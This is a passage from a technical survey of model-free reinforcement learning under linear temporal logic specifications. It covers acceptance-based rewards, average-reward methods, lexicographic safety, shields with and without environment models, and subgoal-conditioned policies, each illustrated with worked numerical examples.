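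The bound applies to the policy with the highest score, which Q-learning still has to find. The scheme has no discount on ordinary floor, so estimates can get stuck at 1 here too, as in the example of the two cells. Starting all estimates at 0 avoids that case, but Bozkurt and colleagues' convergence argument still requires γ to be below 1 everywhere.

### Changing what an acceptance is worth

Some tasks require the robot to reach each of several goals infinitely often. If it has to keep visiting *a*, *b* and *c*, rewarding every visit to any of them would let it collect rewards forever by staying at *a*. Hasanbeig and colleagues avoid this with a changing set of accepting conditions. At first, a visit to any of the three places brings a reward. Once the robot has visited *a*, further visits to *a* bring no reward until it has also visited *b* and *c*, and then a new round begins. The robot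 can visit the places in any order, and it gets a reward after each one instead of only at the end of the round.

They report a proof that, in finite environments, maximising the expected reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues objected that an earlier version of the method could miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1. The moving set cannot prevent the two-route mistake by itself, because that example has only one accepting condition and so there is nothing to move. The choice of route depends entirely on how the agent discounts.

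Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, make the reward depend on the number of acceptances so far in the current episode, counted up to a maximum K. Early acceptances earn less than later ones, which is meant to reduce the agent's incentive to visit places that accept a few times and then fail. In their experiments the reward grew in proportion to the count until it reached an upper limit U of 0.1. The discount factor at an acceptance is 1 minus the reward, as in Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, which is the special case without a counter. The table of action values ignores the count, so the agent doesn't have to learn a separate copy of the product for each count.

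Their theorem states that suitable values of U and γ exist. Their proof sketch also offers explicit ones:

$$U = \frac{1}{C}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{C N + D}.$$

Here C is the expected number of acceptances before a run settles into failure, D is the expected number of non-accepting states it passes before it settles into success, and N is the expected number of steps between acceptances after that. The formulas show which features of an environment require more patience, but they don't always suffice. For the room that fails after 200 acceptances and the corridor that accepts every tenth step, they give U = 0.005 and γ = 0.9995. With a constant reward of U per acceptance, the room scores higher, at about 0.82 to the corridor's 0.48. The formulas leave out the gap in satisfaction probability between policies, which appears in Hahn and colleagues' condition. With stricter values, such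 as U = 0.001 and γ = 0.99999, the room scores 0.59 and the corridor 0.83.

An engineer rarely knows C and D, so Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding both from above by the number of states divided by the smallest non-zero transition probability. This bound can be far too low. Suppose a robot needs ten successful steps in a row, each with probability 1/2, and goes back to the start after any failure. It takes 2,046 steps on average, but the suggested bound, with eleven states, is 22.

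In one of Shao and Kwiatkowska's test environments, a row of accepting cells near the start ends in a trap, and the route that can satisfy the formula leads through a gate that sends the agent onward at random. With the counter, the agent learned faster and more stably than with the methods of Hahn and Bozkurt, while Hasanbeig and colleagues' method failed to converge. Shao and Kwiatkowska's method also failed when U was set to 0.5 or γ to 0.9, but more cautious values than necessary did little harm.

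On a slippery frozen lake, the two fastest variants converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three older methods had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million. Both variants also learned from imagined steps in other automaton states, and one had no counter, so most of the speed-up probably came from the imagined steps. In an office environment, the agent converged in 97 seconds with the counter alone, 70 with imagined steps alone and 28 with both.

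### Average reward without restarts

Training with discounted rewards usually relies on episodes, which let a robot start again after it ruins a run. For a robot that learns continuously, without restarts, Kazemi and colleagues maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Rewarding acceptances should fail here as well, because the average is 0.5 for the room and 0.09 for the corridor. The researchers avoid this problem by restricting the environment and the formula.

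The environment must be "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The formula must be an "absolute liveness" property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does so if any finite stretch of behaviour is added to the start. G F *a* and F G *a* are both examples. Under these two conditions, the highest achievable satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, because an agent that can reach a good pattern can keep trying until it does. These conditions rule out the two-route example, since both of its routes can end in a trap.

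These restrictions exclude the delivery robot's formula, G F *a* ∧ G ¬*d*, because no later behaviour can satisfy it after a visit to *d*. Kazemi and colleagues note that one can turn any satisfiable formula φ into an absolute liveness property by replacing it with F φ. For the delivery robot, this produces G F *a* ∧ F G ¬*d*. The robot can then enter the danger zone any finite number of times, which may be acceptable if the zone is a wet patch of floor but not if it is a stairwell.

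Even if the robot can move freely between cells, the automaton may get stuck in a state. Once the robot commits to "*a* forever" and then enters a cell without the label *a*, no later labels can lead to acceptance. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the robot where it is. Each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, and each reset earns a negative reward *c*.

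The penalty *c* for resetting the automaton has to be large enough. Suppose the task is F G *a* ∨ G F *b*, and a conveyor belt always carries the robot away from *a* after 49 steps, while a round trip to *b* takes ten. The robot can satisfy the formula by visiting *b* repeatedly, which earns 0.1 per step. It can also commit to "*a* forever", collect 49 rewards, reset the automaton when the belt carries it away, and repeat. With *c* = −1, this cycle earns more than 0.9 per step but violates the formula. With *c* = −60, its average reward is negative. The theorem guarantees a correct policy when *c* is below −1/*p*, but the engineer doesn't know *p* in advance. It is a lower bound on how often, in the long run, a policy that never stops resetting uses the reset.

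To learn the policy, Kazemi and colleagues use differential Q-learning. It replaces the discount factor with a running estimate $\bar r$ of the average reward, and corrects each action value in proportion to

$$r - \bar{r} + \max_{u'} Q(s',u') - Q(s,u).$$

An action's value therefore rises if the action leads to more reward than usual. The same correction updates $\bar r$. The method converges in communicating environments if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

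The researchers compared the new method with those of Hahn and Bozkurt on ten tasks, without restarts. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method and task, training for 10 million steps with each combination. The new method had at least one successful combination on every task, while the older methods had none on many tasks. When the researchers allowed the older methods to restart and tuned all three by hand, the results were mixed. On a small frozen lake, the new method took 1 second, Hahn's took 20 and Bozkurt's took 10. On a grid with 1,296 states, the new method took 16 seconds and the others took about 3 each. The new method's advantage is that it can learn without restarts, and speed alone would not be a reason to choose it.

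This work extends a 2022 conference paper by the same group. It also allows environments with some states that the agent eventually leaves for good, provided that adding or removing a finite beginning doesn't change whether a run satisfies the formula. It can also combine a formula with an ordinary reward, so that the agent maximizes that reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. Most of the time, the agent collects the ordinary reward. At each step, it enters a second mode with small probability β and then earns less until the next acceptance.

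A policy with finite memory may not be able to do this perfectly. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step for resting away from *a* but must visit *a* infinitely often. If it rests for *k* steps between visits, it earns *k*/(*k* + 2) per step on average. It can reach an average of 1 only by making the rests longer and longer, so it must keep counting higher. With a small enough β, a finite-memory policy can get as close to the optimum as the engineer likes.

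### Rewarding the whole loop

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* removes the restrictions on both the formula and the environment. It covers all ω-regular objectives, which are the properties that Büchi automata can express.

A long-run average of rewards that depend only on the current step cannot capture every task. If the task is to visit the shelf exactly once, a robot that makes the visit and then rests forever has the same average as one that never goes. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help the designer choose rewards that distinguish the two.

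The paper's reward machine therefore tracks the automaton state, and it rewards more than acceptances. It searches the product for loops. A loop is a set of states with one chosen action in each, and an agent that takes those actions stays in the set forever and satisfies the acceptance condition. The agent earns 1 at every step while it follows a loop. The corridor therefore also earns 1 during the nine steps between acceptances, so its average is 0.9 and the room's is 0.5. The rewards stop if the agent departs from the chosen actions. Without this rule, the robot could earn the full reward by idling in a region where it could accept but never does.

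If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton. Otherwise the machine has to record every transition the agent has made and look for loops among them. At first it may reward a loop that isn't safe. Suppose the robot has stepped east from some cell twenty times without slipping, so the machine treats a loop through that cell as safe and rewards it. If the robot can slip into *d* there, it eventually will, and the rewards will end. The rewards collected by mistake do not affect the average over an infinite run.

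The paper proves that a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability. It also proves that for any policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. An earlier result ruled out such a translation from satisfaction to reward for machines that read only labels, but the paper's machine also reads the environment's states and the agent's actions.

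The translation can require a huge number of memory states. A product with 3,000 pairs, four actions and three possible outcomes per action has 36,000 possible transitions, so there are up to 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ different records of which transitions can occur, and each is a separate memory state. Such a record is also part of a world model, even if it contains no probabilities, so the translation is only loosely model-free.

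The learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round *k* the discount factor is 1 − 1/*k*, the permitted error is 1/*k* and the permitted probability of failure is 1/*k*². Since the sum of 1/*k*² is finite, with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail and the policy is optimal in every round after some point. Unlike all the discounted schemes, this algorithm does not require choosing a discount factor in advance. But the agent cannot detect when it has reached that point, and no limit on the number of rounds needed to reach it holds for every environment.

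## Finding out which actions to avoid

The automaton shows that every pair containing q₂ is a trap, but not which actions lead into *d*. The robot has to learn which ones do by taking them, unless someone tells it about the floor beforehand.

### How a bad outcome spreads backwards

Suppose a one-way chute leads from a junction through two cells into *d*. A robot that enters the chute can't turn back, so its mistake comes three steps before the violation. Let the action values estimate the chance of staying safe. They all start at 1, being in *d* is worth 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the floor is dry. The estimates then change as follows:

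| Falls into *d* so far | Enter the chute | Leave the first cell | Leave the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Each correction uses the current estimate for the next state, so the low value moves back one step per run. Walking past the chute keeps its value of 1, but the robot has no reason to prefer it until the third fall. With twenty cells in the chute, the robot would need 21 falls to form that preference. Replaying stored transitions in reverse order could reduce the number of falls to one, but not to zero.

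The low value stops spreading at the junction because Q-learning values a state by its best action, and the junction still has a good one. On a slippery floor, the values settle in between. If a step slips into *d* with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe, its value approaches 0.9, and the robot takes ten attempts on average to slip once.

In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) call safety especially challenging for model-free learning because the agent has to try many unsafe behaviours to learn that they are unsafe. A fall may destroy a real robot, so an engineer has to supply some knowledge in advance or let the robot ask a mentor before a risky step.

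### Safety first, then progress, then quality

The rewards for acceptance in the previous section are a poor way to find dangerous actions. If all estimates start at 0, an action that leads to a trap looks the same as one that the robot hasn't explored. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, therefore give safety its own table of action values. The agent receives a small reward *r* in every safe state, with a discount factor of 1 − *r*. A run that stays safe forever has a return of 1, while one that breaks the rule after *n* steps has a return of

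$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

In their experiment, *r* is 0.0001. A violation after 1,000 steps then gives a return of about 0.10, but one after 10,000 steps gives about 0.63, which is still too high. A smaller *r* reduces both returns, but how small it has to be depends on the environment, as with the discount factors for liveness.

The agent has two more tables, one for a second formula, which can include liveness requirements, and one for an ordinary reward such as speed or energy saved. It chooses an action in three steps:

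1. It keeps the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance of the best in that state, and prunes the rest.
2. Of these, it keeps the actions whose value for the second formula is within a tolerance of the best.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest ordinary reward, or occasionally a random one of those that remain.

This order is called lexicographic because a lower priority matters only when the higher ones are tied, as with letters in a dictionary. The agent updates all three tables after every step, so it learns about safety at the same time as the rest. The random choices in the last step stop it from collecting the ordinary reward forever without making the next delivery.

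Pruning doesn't protect the agent during training, because the agent sometimes explores by taking a random action from the full set, including the pruned ones. The probability of this fell from 0.5 to 0.005 in the experiment.

That experiment used a grid of five rows and six columns, as slippery as the warehouse floor. The safety rule was G ¬(*d* ∧ X *d*), which forbids spending two consecutive steps in the cell labelled *d*. The second formula was G F *b* ∧ F G *c*, which requires the agent to settle in the right-hand part of the grid and keep visiting one cell there. The agent could reach that part through *d* or by passing between cells that it could never leave once it entered them.

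| Route | Chance of keeping the safety rule | Chance of satisfying the second formula | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *d* | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Through the gap | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An agent that maximised the probability of satisfying both formulas would go through *d*, breaking the safety rule one time in five. The lexicographic agent learned to use the gap instead.

After about 131,000 episodes, the agent had pruned every action except "left" in the cell to the left of *d*, and every action except "right" in the cell to the right. The agent can slip sideways, so even a step up or down from those cells could take it into *d*, where it could slip against the wall or an obstacle and stay for a second step. The pruned actions were therefore two steps away from the violation. To satisfy the second formula, the agent also pruned every action that might lead to an inescapable cell,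 except in the gap, where it had to take that risk. Its ordinary reward came from one cell on the right, and after reaching that cell it collected about 85 of a possible 88.

A strict order of priorities can stop the robot from ever making a delivery. If every trip to *a* carries a tiny risk and the robot can rest somewhere with none, the safest policy is to rest forever. The tolerances reduce this problem. They ended at 0.05 in the experiment, so pruning can keep an action that lowers the chance of staying safe by up to five percentage points. But taking many such actions can add up to a large risk.

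### Shields and the knowledge behind them

A shield can block a dangerous action before the agent has tried it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from two automata. The first tracks the safety rule, and the second, called the abstraction, describes in coarse terms what the environment might do.

The product of the two automata is a game in which, at each turn, the environment produces an observation and the agent responds with an action. Software solves the game backwards, starting by marking as lost every state in which the agent has already broken the rule. It then marks any state where some possible observation would leave the agent with only actions that lead to lost states, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the unmarked states, the agent always has an action that keeps it out of the lost ones, whatever the environment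 does. The shield allows exactly those actions. Danger spreads backwards from failures as it did in the chute, but the software can work this out without a robot having to fall.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, while up to one litre per second flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. The agent can learn everything else, including how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the designer doesn't know.

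For this construction, the designer has to supply:

- the safety rule;
- a function that turns each environment state into an observation, such as the water level;
- an abstraction that permits every sequence of observations and actions that the real environment can produce.

The abstraction needs no probabilities or rewards, and it may permit events that never happen, but it must not omit anything that can happen. If the valve sometimes let in three litres per second, the tank could overflow despite the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate model of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable when safety depends on the environment's state. The abstraction is a coarse world model, so a system with this kind of shield isn't model-free, even if the agent in it is.

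A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe action, so the shield has to stay in place after training. A shield can also screen a language model's tool calls.

In one experiment, an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and left the score unchanged.

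### When some risk is acceptable

On a slippery floor, such a shield blocks every step that could end in *d*, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. This may leave the robot with almost nothing to do. A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities to allow small risks. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action *u* in state *s* as

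$$\mathrm{risk}(s,u)=\sum_{s'}T(s,u,s')\,P_{\min}(s'),$$

where P_min(*s′*) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from *s′*. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones. Their software connects such shields to standard reinforcement learning code in Python, but the engineer still has to provide a model of the environment.

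A threshold for each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the robot takes fifty actions, each with an independent 4% risk of a violation. The shield allows them all, yet the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used shields of this type guarantee no level of safety over a run.

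They also proved that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit and still allow every policy that respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to a left or a right hall, each with a shortcut that always ends in *d*, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the halls is acceptable. To allow both such policies, the shield has to allow both shortcuts. But then it also allows a policy that takes whichever shortcut it reaches, and that policy violates the rule every time. The shield observes only the hall that the robot entered, so it can't tell what the robot would have done in the other.

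### Attempts to do without a given model

Several groups have tried to shield an agent without a description of the environment. Waga and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn an automaton from the agent's runs during training and compute a shield from it. The learning algorithm merges histories that have behaved alike so far. If an action led to a violation after one of these histories, the shield can block it after the others, even if the agent has never tried it there. The automaton is a learned model, so it can be wrong about anything the runs haven't yet revealed. The method substantially reduced undesired events during training, but it can't guarantee that there will be none.

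*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) describes an agent that becomes less cautious with experience. The agent can see the labels of nearby cells and starts with a belief about how its actions work, which it improves by counting their outcomes. Before each step, it estimates each action's risk of leading to an unsafe cell soon afterwards, assuming it makes the worst possible choices after that step. It rules out actions whose estimated risk reaches a critical level. On its first visit to a cell, it considers only the safest action. With more visits, it considers more actions and looks fewer steps ahead. The paper compares the agent to a trainee helicopter pilot, who first lifts off only briefly and stays in the air longer with practice.

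The agent still uses Q-learning to choose among the permitted actions, but its outcome counts are a learned world model. The theoretical guarantee applies to the policy the agent eventually learns. Safety during training depends on estimates that may be poor at first, and no theorem bounds the number of violations.

The cautious zone greatly reduced failures. In one test, a robot had to cross a narrow bridge on a grid of 400 cells, where 15% of moves went in a random direction. The robot entered an unsafe cell in 36% of training episodes without the cautious zone and in none of 500 episodes with it. Learning converged after 170 episodes with the zone and 500 without it. In the game *Pacman*, the zone raised the success rate from 47% to 89%. The paper reports success rates instead of returns.

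The bridge result depends partly on tuning. The researchers set the critical level at 0.82 knowing how slippery the grid was, and they recommend a more conservative setting when the environment is unknown. Such a setting might have stopped the robot from crossing the bridge.

**Intervals from samples.** In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn an explicit model and track its uncertainty. They sample every action in every state of a simulator and calculate an interval for each transition probability. If 10 of 100 steps from a cell slipped into *d*, a 95% interval for the probability of slipping would run from about 0.05 to 0.18. With 1,000 slips in 10,000 steps, it would narrow to about 0.094 to 0.106. They compute the shield as if an adversary chose the worst probabilities within these intervals.

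To limit the risk of a whole run, the shield gives the agent a budget, which is the probability of violation that it may still incur. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget *v*(*s′*) to every state that it might reach next. If its current budget is *y*, the shield requires

$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\;\le\;y,$$

where P ranges over all distributions that fit the intervals. A state that violates the rule always needs a budget of 1. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.15 and could continue safely after any outcome other than *d*. With 100 samples, the shield blocks the step, because its risk could be 0.18. With 10,000 samples, it allows the same step.

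The budgets also solve the problem of the two halls. Before the coin toss, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left hall and 0 to the right, or the reverse. This allows either policy but prevents the agent from combining them. Heck and colleagues' proof doesn't apply because their shields don't receive such assignments in advance.

This method has the strongest guarantee of the four. Every policy that the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation below the limit, both during training and afterwards, with a confidence that the engineer chooses. But samples alone can't show that an action will never slip into *d*, however often it has been tried without doing so. The engineer therefore also has to know which transitions are possible, or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. The samples also have to include the dangerous actions, so the violations happen in the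 simulator instead.

The researchers tested their shields on a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and *Pacman*, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The shields met the safety limit, and with more samples their return approached that of a shield with a known model. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, small samples left the intervals too wide to build a shield. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high returns but frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the main evidence that the limit holds is the proof.

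**A learned critic.** Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid estimating transition probabilities altogether. Their agent chooses between options, which are ready-made routines of several actions, such as driving to the next intersection in a given direction. A short logic program gives the probability *p*(*s*, *u*) that a single action is safe. A critic C(*s*, *o*) learns the probability that the whole of option *o* will be safe from state *s*. After each step, the agent moves the critic's estimate towards

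$$p(s,u)\,\big[\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,C(s',o)\big],$$

where β(*s′*) is the probability that the option ends at *s′*. If the option ends there, only the current step counts. Otherwise, the agent multiplies the safety of this step by the estimated safety of the rest. A dangerous last step therefore lowers the estimates for earlier ones, as in the chute.

The agent then multiplies its probability of choosing each option by the critic's estimate of that option's safety and rescales the results. If it was equally likely to choose two options with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, it now chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. The shield makes the dangerous option less likely but doesn't block it.

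This is the only one of the four methods that learns no transition model, but it is given a tiny one: the logic program states which neighbouring cell each action leads to. The designer also supplies the options, the safety rules and sensors for adjacent cells. The paper proves that the critic's equation has a single solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The theorem doesn't limit how many violations occur during or after learning.

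The experiments used a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route at certain times. On the larger map, a shielded agent that learned its critic during training had 83% fewer violations than an agent that used the same options with an adjustable penalty for violations. In the tuning runs, the penalized agent had about 770 violations and reached a return of 0.60, so an 83% reduction would leave about 130. The shielded agent still learned an optimal policy. Several other methods also had few violations on this map, but only because they never learned to reach the goal.

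On a smaller map, the car repeated its previous action 30% of the time, whatever the agent chose. The new method had 75% fewer violations there than a shield that checks only the next action, and both methods reached nearly optimal returns. A critic trained in advance reduced violations by 98% on the smaller map and almost eliminated them on the larger one. But it had already learned from earlier transitions, so the reductions of 75% and 83% better indicate what an agent can do from scratch.

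### Shields that also require progress

Blocking actions can't enforce a liveness requirement, because a robot that rests forever never takes a forbidden step. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce both kinds of requirement with a "strategy template", which marks three types of action:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take. For the delivery robot, these include any step that could slip into *d*.
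- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often. If the task is F G *a*, leaving *a* is such an action.
- Live groups, which are sets of actions that make progress. If the agent keeps returning to the states where a group is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

Software computes the template from the formula and the transition graph, which records the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The graph is enough because the aim is to satisfy the specification with certainty or with probability 1. Finding the best policy when neither is possible would also require the probabilities. The shield doesn't learn the graph, so the engineer has to know it.

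A STAR is a shield that applies such a template to a policy the agent has already learned. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. Each time the agent takes a co-live action, the shield lowers that action's future probability. It also counts the visits on which the agent could have taken an action from a live group but didn't, and raises the probability of those actions by γ times the count. Finally, it rescales the probabilities and removes any action whose share is at or below a threshold θ.

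Suppose the robot's learned policy in some cell is to rest with probability 0.8 and step towards *a* with probability 0.2. Let γ and θ both be 0.1. After five visits without progress, the step has weight 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 against 0.8 for resting, so the probability of stepping is 0.47. After twenty visits it is 0.73. After seventy, the probability of resting is only 0.1, so the shield removes that action and the robot has to step towards *a*. The count then returns to zero. With γ = 1, the robot has to take the step after seven visits.

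The engineer can change γ while the robot is running, for instance to send it to a charger when its battery is low. Anand and colleagues proved that the shielded policy satisfies the specification for every positive γ, if the robot starts in a state from which the specification can be satisfied. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the engineer can make the loss of reward as small as they like by making γ and θ small enough. For example, if the policy maximises average reward, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other.

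The experiments used 383 random grids and policies trained only to maximise average reward. The shield had to make the robot keep visiting a particular region. Occasional random actions would also achieve this in the long run, because the robot would eventually wander into the region. For a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than one taking occasional random actions. Raising γ increased the visits and lowered the reward, and both effects were stronger when the region was far from the rewarding cells.

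In another test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. The STAR guided it to the pad without retraining the policy. A shield that only blocked unsafe actions could have prevented crashes, but it might not have brought the lander to the pad.

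## Combining behaviours to make progress

A STAR relies on a transition graph to identify the actions that make progress. A model-free agent has no such graph, but the automaton still shows which labels it needs next. Suppose the warehouse robot must reach *a* and then *b*, avoiding *d* until then. The formula is ¬*d* U (*a* ∧ (¬*d* U *b*)). If no cell has more than one of these labels, the automaton divides the task as follows:

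| Automaton state | Labels to reach | Labels to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| q₀: looking for *a* | {*a*} | {*d*} |
| q₁: looking for *b* | {*b*} | {*d*} |
| q₂: finished (accepting) | none | none |

Entering *d* from q₀ or q₁ leads to a fourth state that the automaton can't leave. Once the robot has reached *b*, it may go anywhere, including *d*.

The rows for q₀ and q₁ are reach-avoid subgoals. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, derive such subgoals from any path through the automaton. At step *i* of the path, the labels to reach and to avoid are

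$$A_i^{+}=\{\sigma : \delta(q_i,\sigma)=q_{i+1}\},\qquad A_i^{-}=\{\sigma : \delta(q_i,\sigma)\notin\{q_i,q_{i+1}\}\},$$

where δ is the automaton's transition table. A label in neither set changes nothing, so the robot can pass through *b* on its way to *a*.

If the task never ends, the path has to lead into a cycle that contains an accepting state. For the delivery robot, one such cycle alternates between reaching *a* and leaving it, avoiding *d* throughout. Some formulas allow several paths, such as "visit *a* and *b* in either order", which has one path for each order. Software finds the paths by searching the automaton, which requires no knowledge of the environment.

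A robot that can reach any label while avoiding any others has the behaviours it needs to satisfy many formulas, but it can't always combine them.

### A room with no way on

Suppose two rooms have the label *a*. The near one is three steps away, and its door locks behind the robot. The far one is eight steps away, and *b* is six steps beyond it. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for completing its current subgoal, *a*, and discounts by 0.9 per step, the near room is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the far room 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the robot enters the near room and can never reach *b*. If the reward came only at *b*, the near room would be worth 0 and the far room 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23.

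Even without locking doors, the nearest *a* may be a long way from *b*, and the robot then takes a detour.

Q-learning on the product avoids this mistake because the value of stepping into the near room depends on the value of being there in q₁, which is zero. An agent makes the mistake when it treats the subgoals as separate tasks. It might do this because the reward for the whole task is too rare to learn from, or because it has to reuse its skills for other formulas.

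### Separate values for the goal and the constraint

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains a robot on a single formula but includes the current subgoals in its input alongside the automaton state. A run that misses its subgoal can then serve as an example of how to reach wherever the robot ended up. For each automaton state, software also extracts a safety condition from the transitions that lead to failure. This condition can change during the task, just as *d* stops being forbidden once the robot has reached *b*.

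The agent learns two values for each action. The goal value is the usual discounted reward, with a reward of 1 in accepting states. The safety value estimates how close the rest of the run will come to a violation at its worst moment. It relies on a number *c*(*s*, *u*) that is positive where the safety condition holds and negative where it fails, such as the distance to an obstacle. After each step, the agent moves the safety value of *u* in *s* towards

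$$\gamma_c \min\{c(s,u),\; Q^c(s',u')\} + (1-\gamma_c)\,c(s,u),$$

where *u′* is the action that the current policy would take next. The agent then prunes every action whose safety value is not above zero and takes the remaining one with the highest goal value.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 units away from an obstacle, and its next step leads to a position from which it will end up 0.1 units inside the obstacle. With γ_c = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the robot still allows the step. With γ_c = 0.99, the target is about −0.09, so the robot rules it out. Manganaris and colleagues therefore raise γ_c towards 1 during training. They proved that the method converges to the best policy when there are finitely many states and actions and the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds.

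In the more common approach, the agent estimates a discounted sum of penalties, and the engineer must choose the largest sum to permit. If the agent estimates a minimum instead, the engineer doesn't need to choose a threshold, because only the sign matters. But the safety value is an average over possible runs, so on a slippery floor it can be positive even when some runs enter an obstacle. If a step ends 0.1 inside an obstacle one time in ten and otherwise stays 0.5 clear, its expected minimum is 0.44, and the agent allows it.

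The researchers tested the method on a simulated point robot, quadcopter and four-legged robot, after 5 million training steps each. On tasks with obstacles, it succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, while two older methods succeeded in at most 15%. One older method used a reward machine with extra rewards for progress. The other, the Logical Options Framework, learned a separate policy for each subgoal and penalised violations. On tasks without obstacles, the Logical Options Framework usually did about as well as the new method, so the main gain was in safety.

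The 60% success rate was an average over five training runs. The reported standard deviation of 54.8 points is possible only if three runs always succeeded and two never did. For the endless task, success meant completing at least one loop in 1,000 steps without a violation.

Both additions raised the success rate. When the researchers stopped reusing failed attempts, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When they replaced the minimum with a sum of penalties, success on the tasks with obstacles fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a policy in simulation to move a robot arm to three places in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on the real arm.

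The method requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes formulas such as F G *a*. Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge that the learned goal value doesn't fully account for what comes after the current subgoals, so the method could still go wrong when a room is a dead end.

### A policy that takes the formula as input

Most of the agents described so far learn to satisfy one formula and must be retrained for a new one. LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) made the formula part of the policy's input. Software updates the formula by progression, and a graph neural network encodes its syntax tree for the policy. The policy has to learn from rewards what "until" and "eventually" mean. LTL2Action also can't learn endless tasks such as G F *a*, because it relies on progression.

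Jackermeier and Abate use an automaton to handle the temporal operators. Their policy takes a sequence of reach-avoid subgoals and is trained without formulas. Each training episode starts with a random sequence. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing it and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. The network turns each set of labels into a vector, then reads the vectors from the last subgoal to the first, because the earliest subgoals matter most for the next action.

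Given a new formula, the agent works in three steps:

1. Software builds the automaton and lists the paths to accepting cycles. It cuts off endless sequences after a fixed number of cycles.
2. The agent uses the value function it learned in training to estimate how well it would do on each sequence, and picks the best.
3. It follows that sequence until the automaton changes state, and then chooses again.

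The choice takes safety into account. If the task is to reach either green or yellow without touching blue, and a blue zone lies in front of the green one, the agent can choose yellow.

The policy's input includes *b* while the robot is still looking for *a*, so the robot can learn to go past the near room when *b* comes next and to enter it when nothing comes after *a*. To do this, it must have met such rooms in training and be able to recognise them. By Richens and colleagues' theorem, a policy that is competent at such a wide range of goals may also encode a model of its environment.

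Jackermeier and Abate discount every step, although they know this can favour a faster policy over one that is more likely to satisfy the formula. They consider speed important enough in practice to accept a slightly lower probability of satisfying the formula.

One test environment is LetterWorld, a grid of 49 cells where twelve letters each appear twice in random places. On five complex formulas, the new policy succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, compared with 41% to 79% for LTL2Action. The researchers also tested GCRL-LTL, which plans a route through the automaton but pursues one label at a time. On one formula, GCRL-LTL and the new policy both always succeeded, but GCRL-LTL took 25.6 steps on average and the new policy took 9.5.

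### The case for one subgoal at a time

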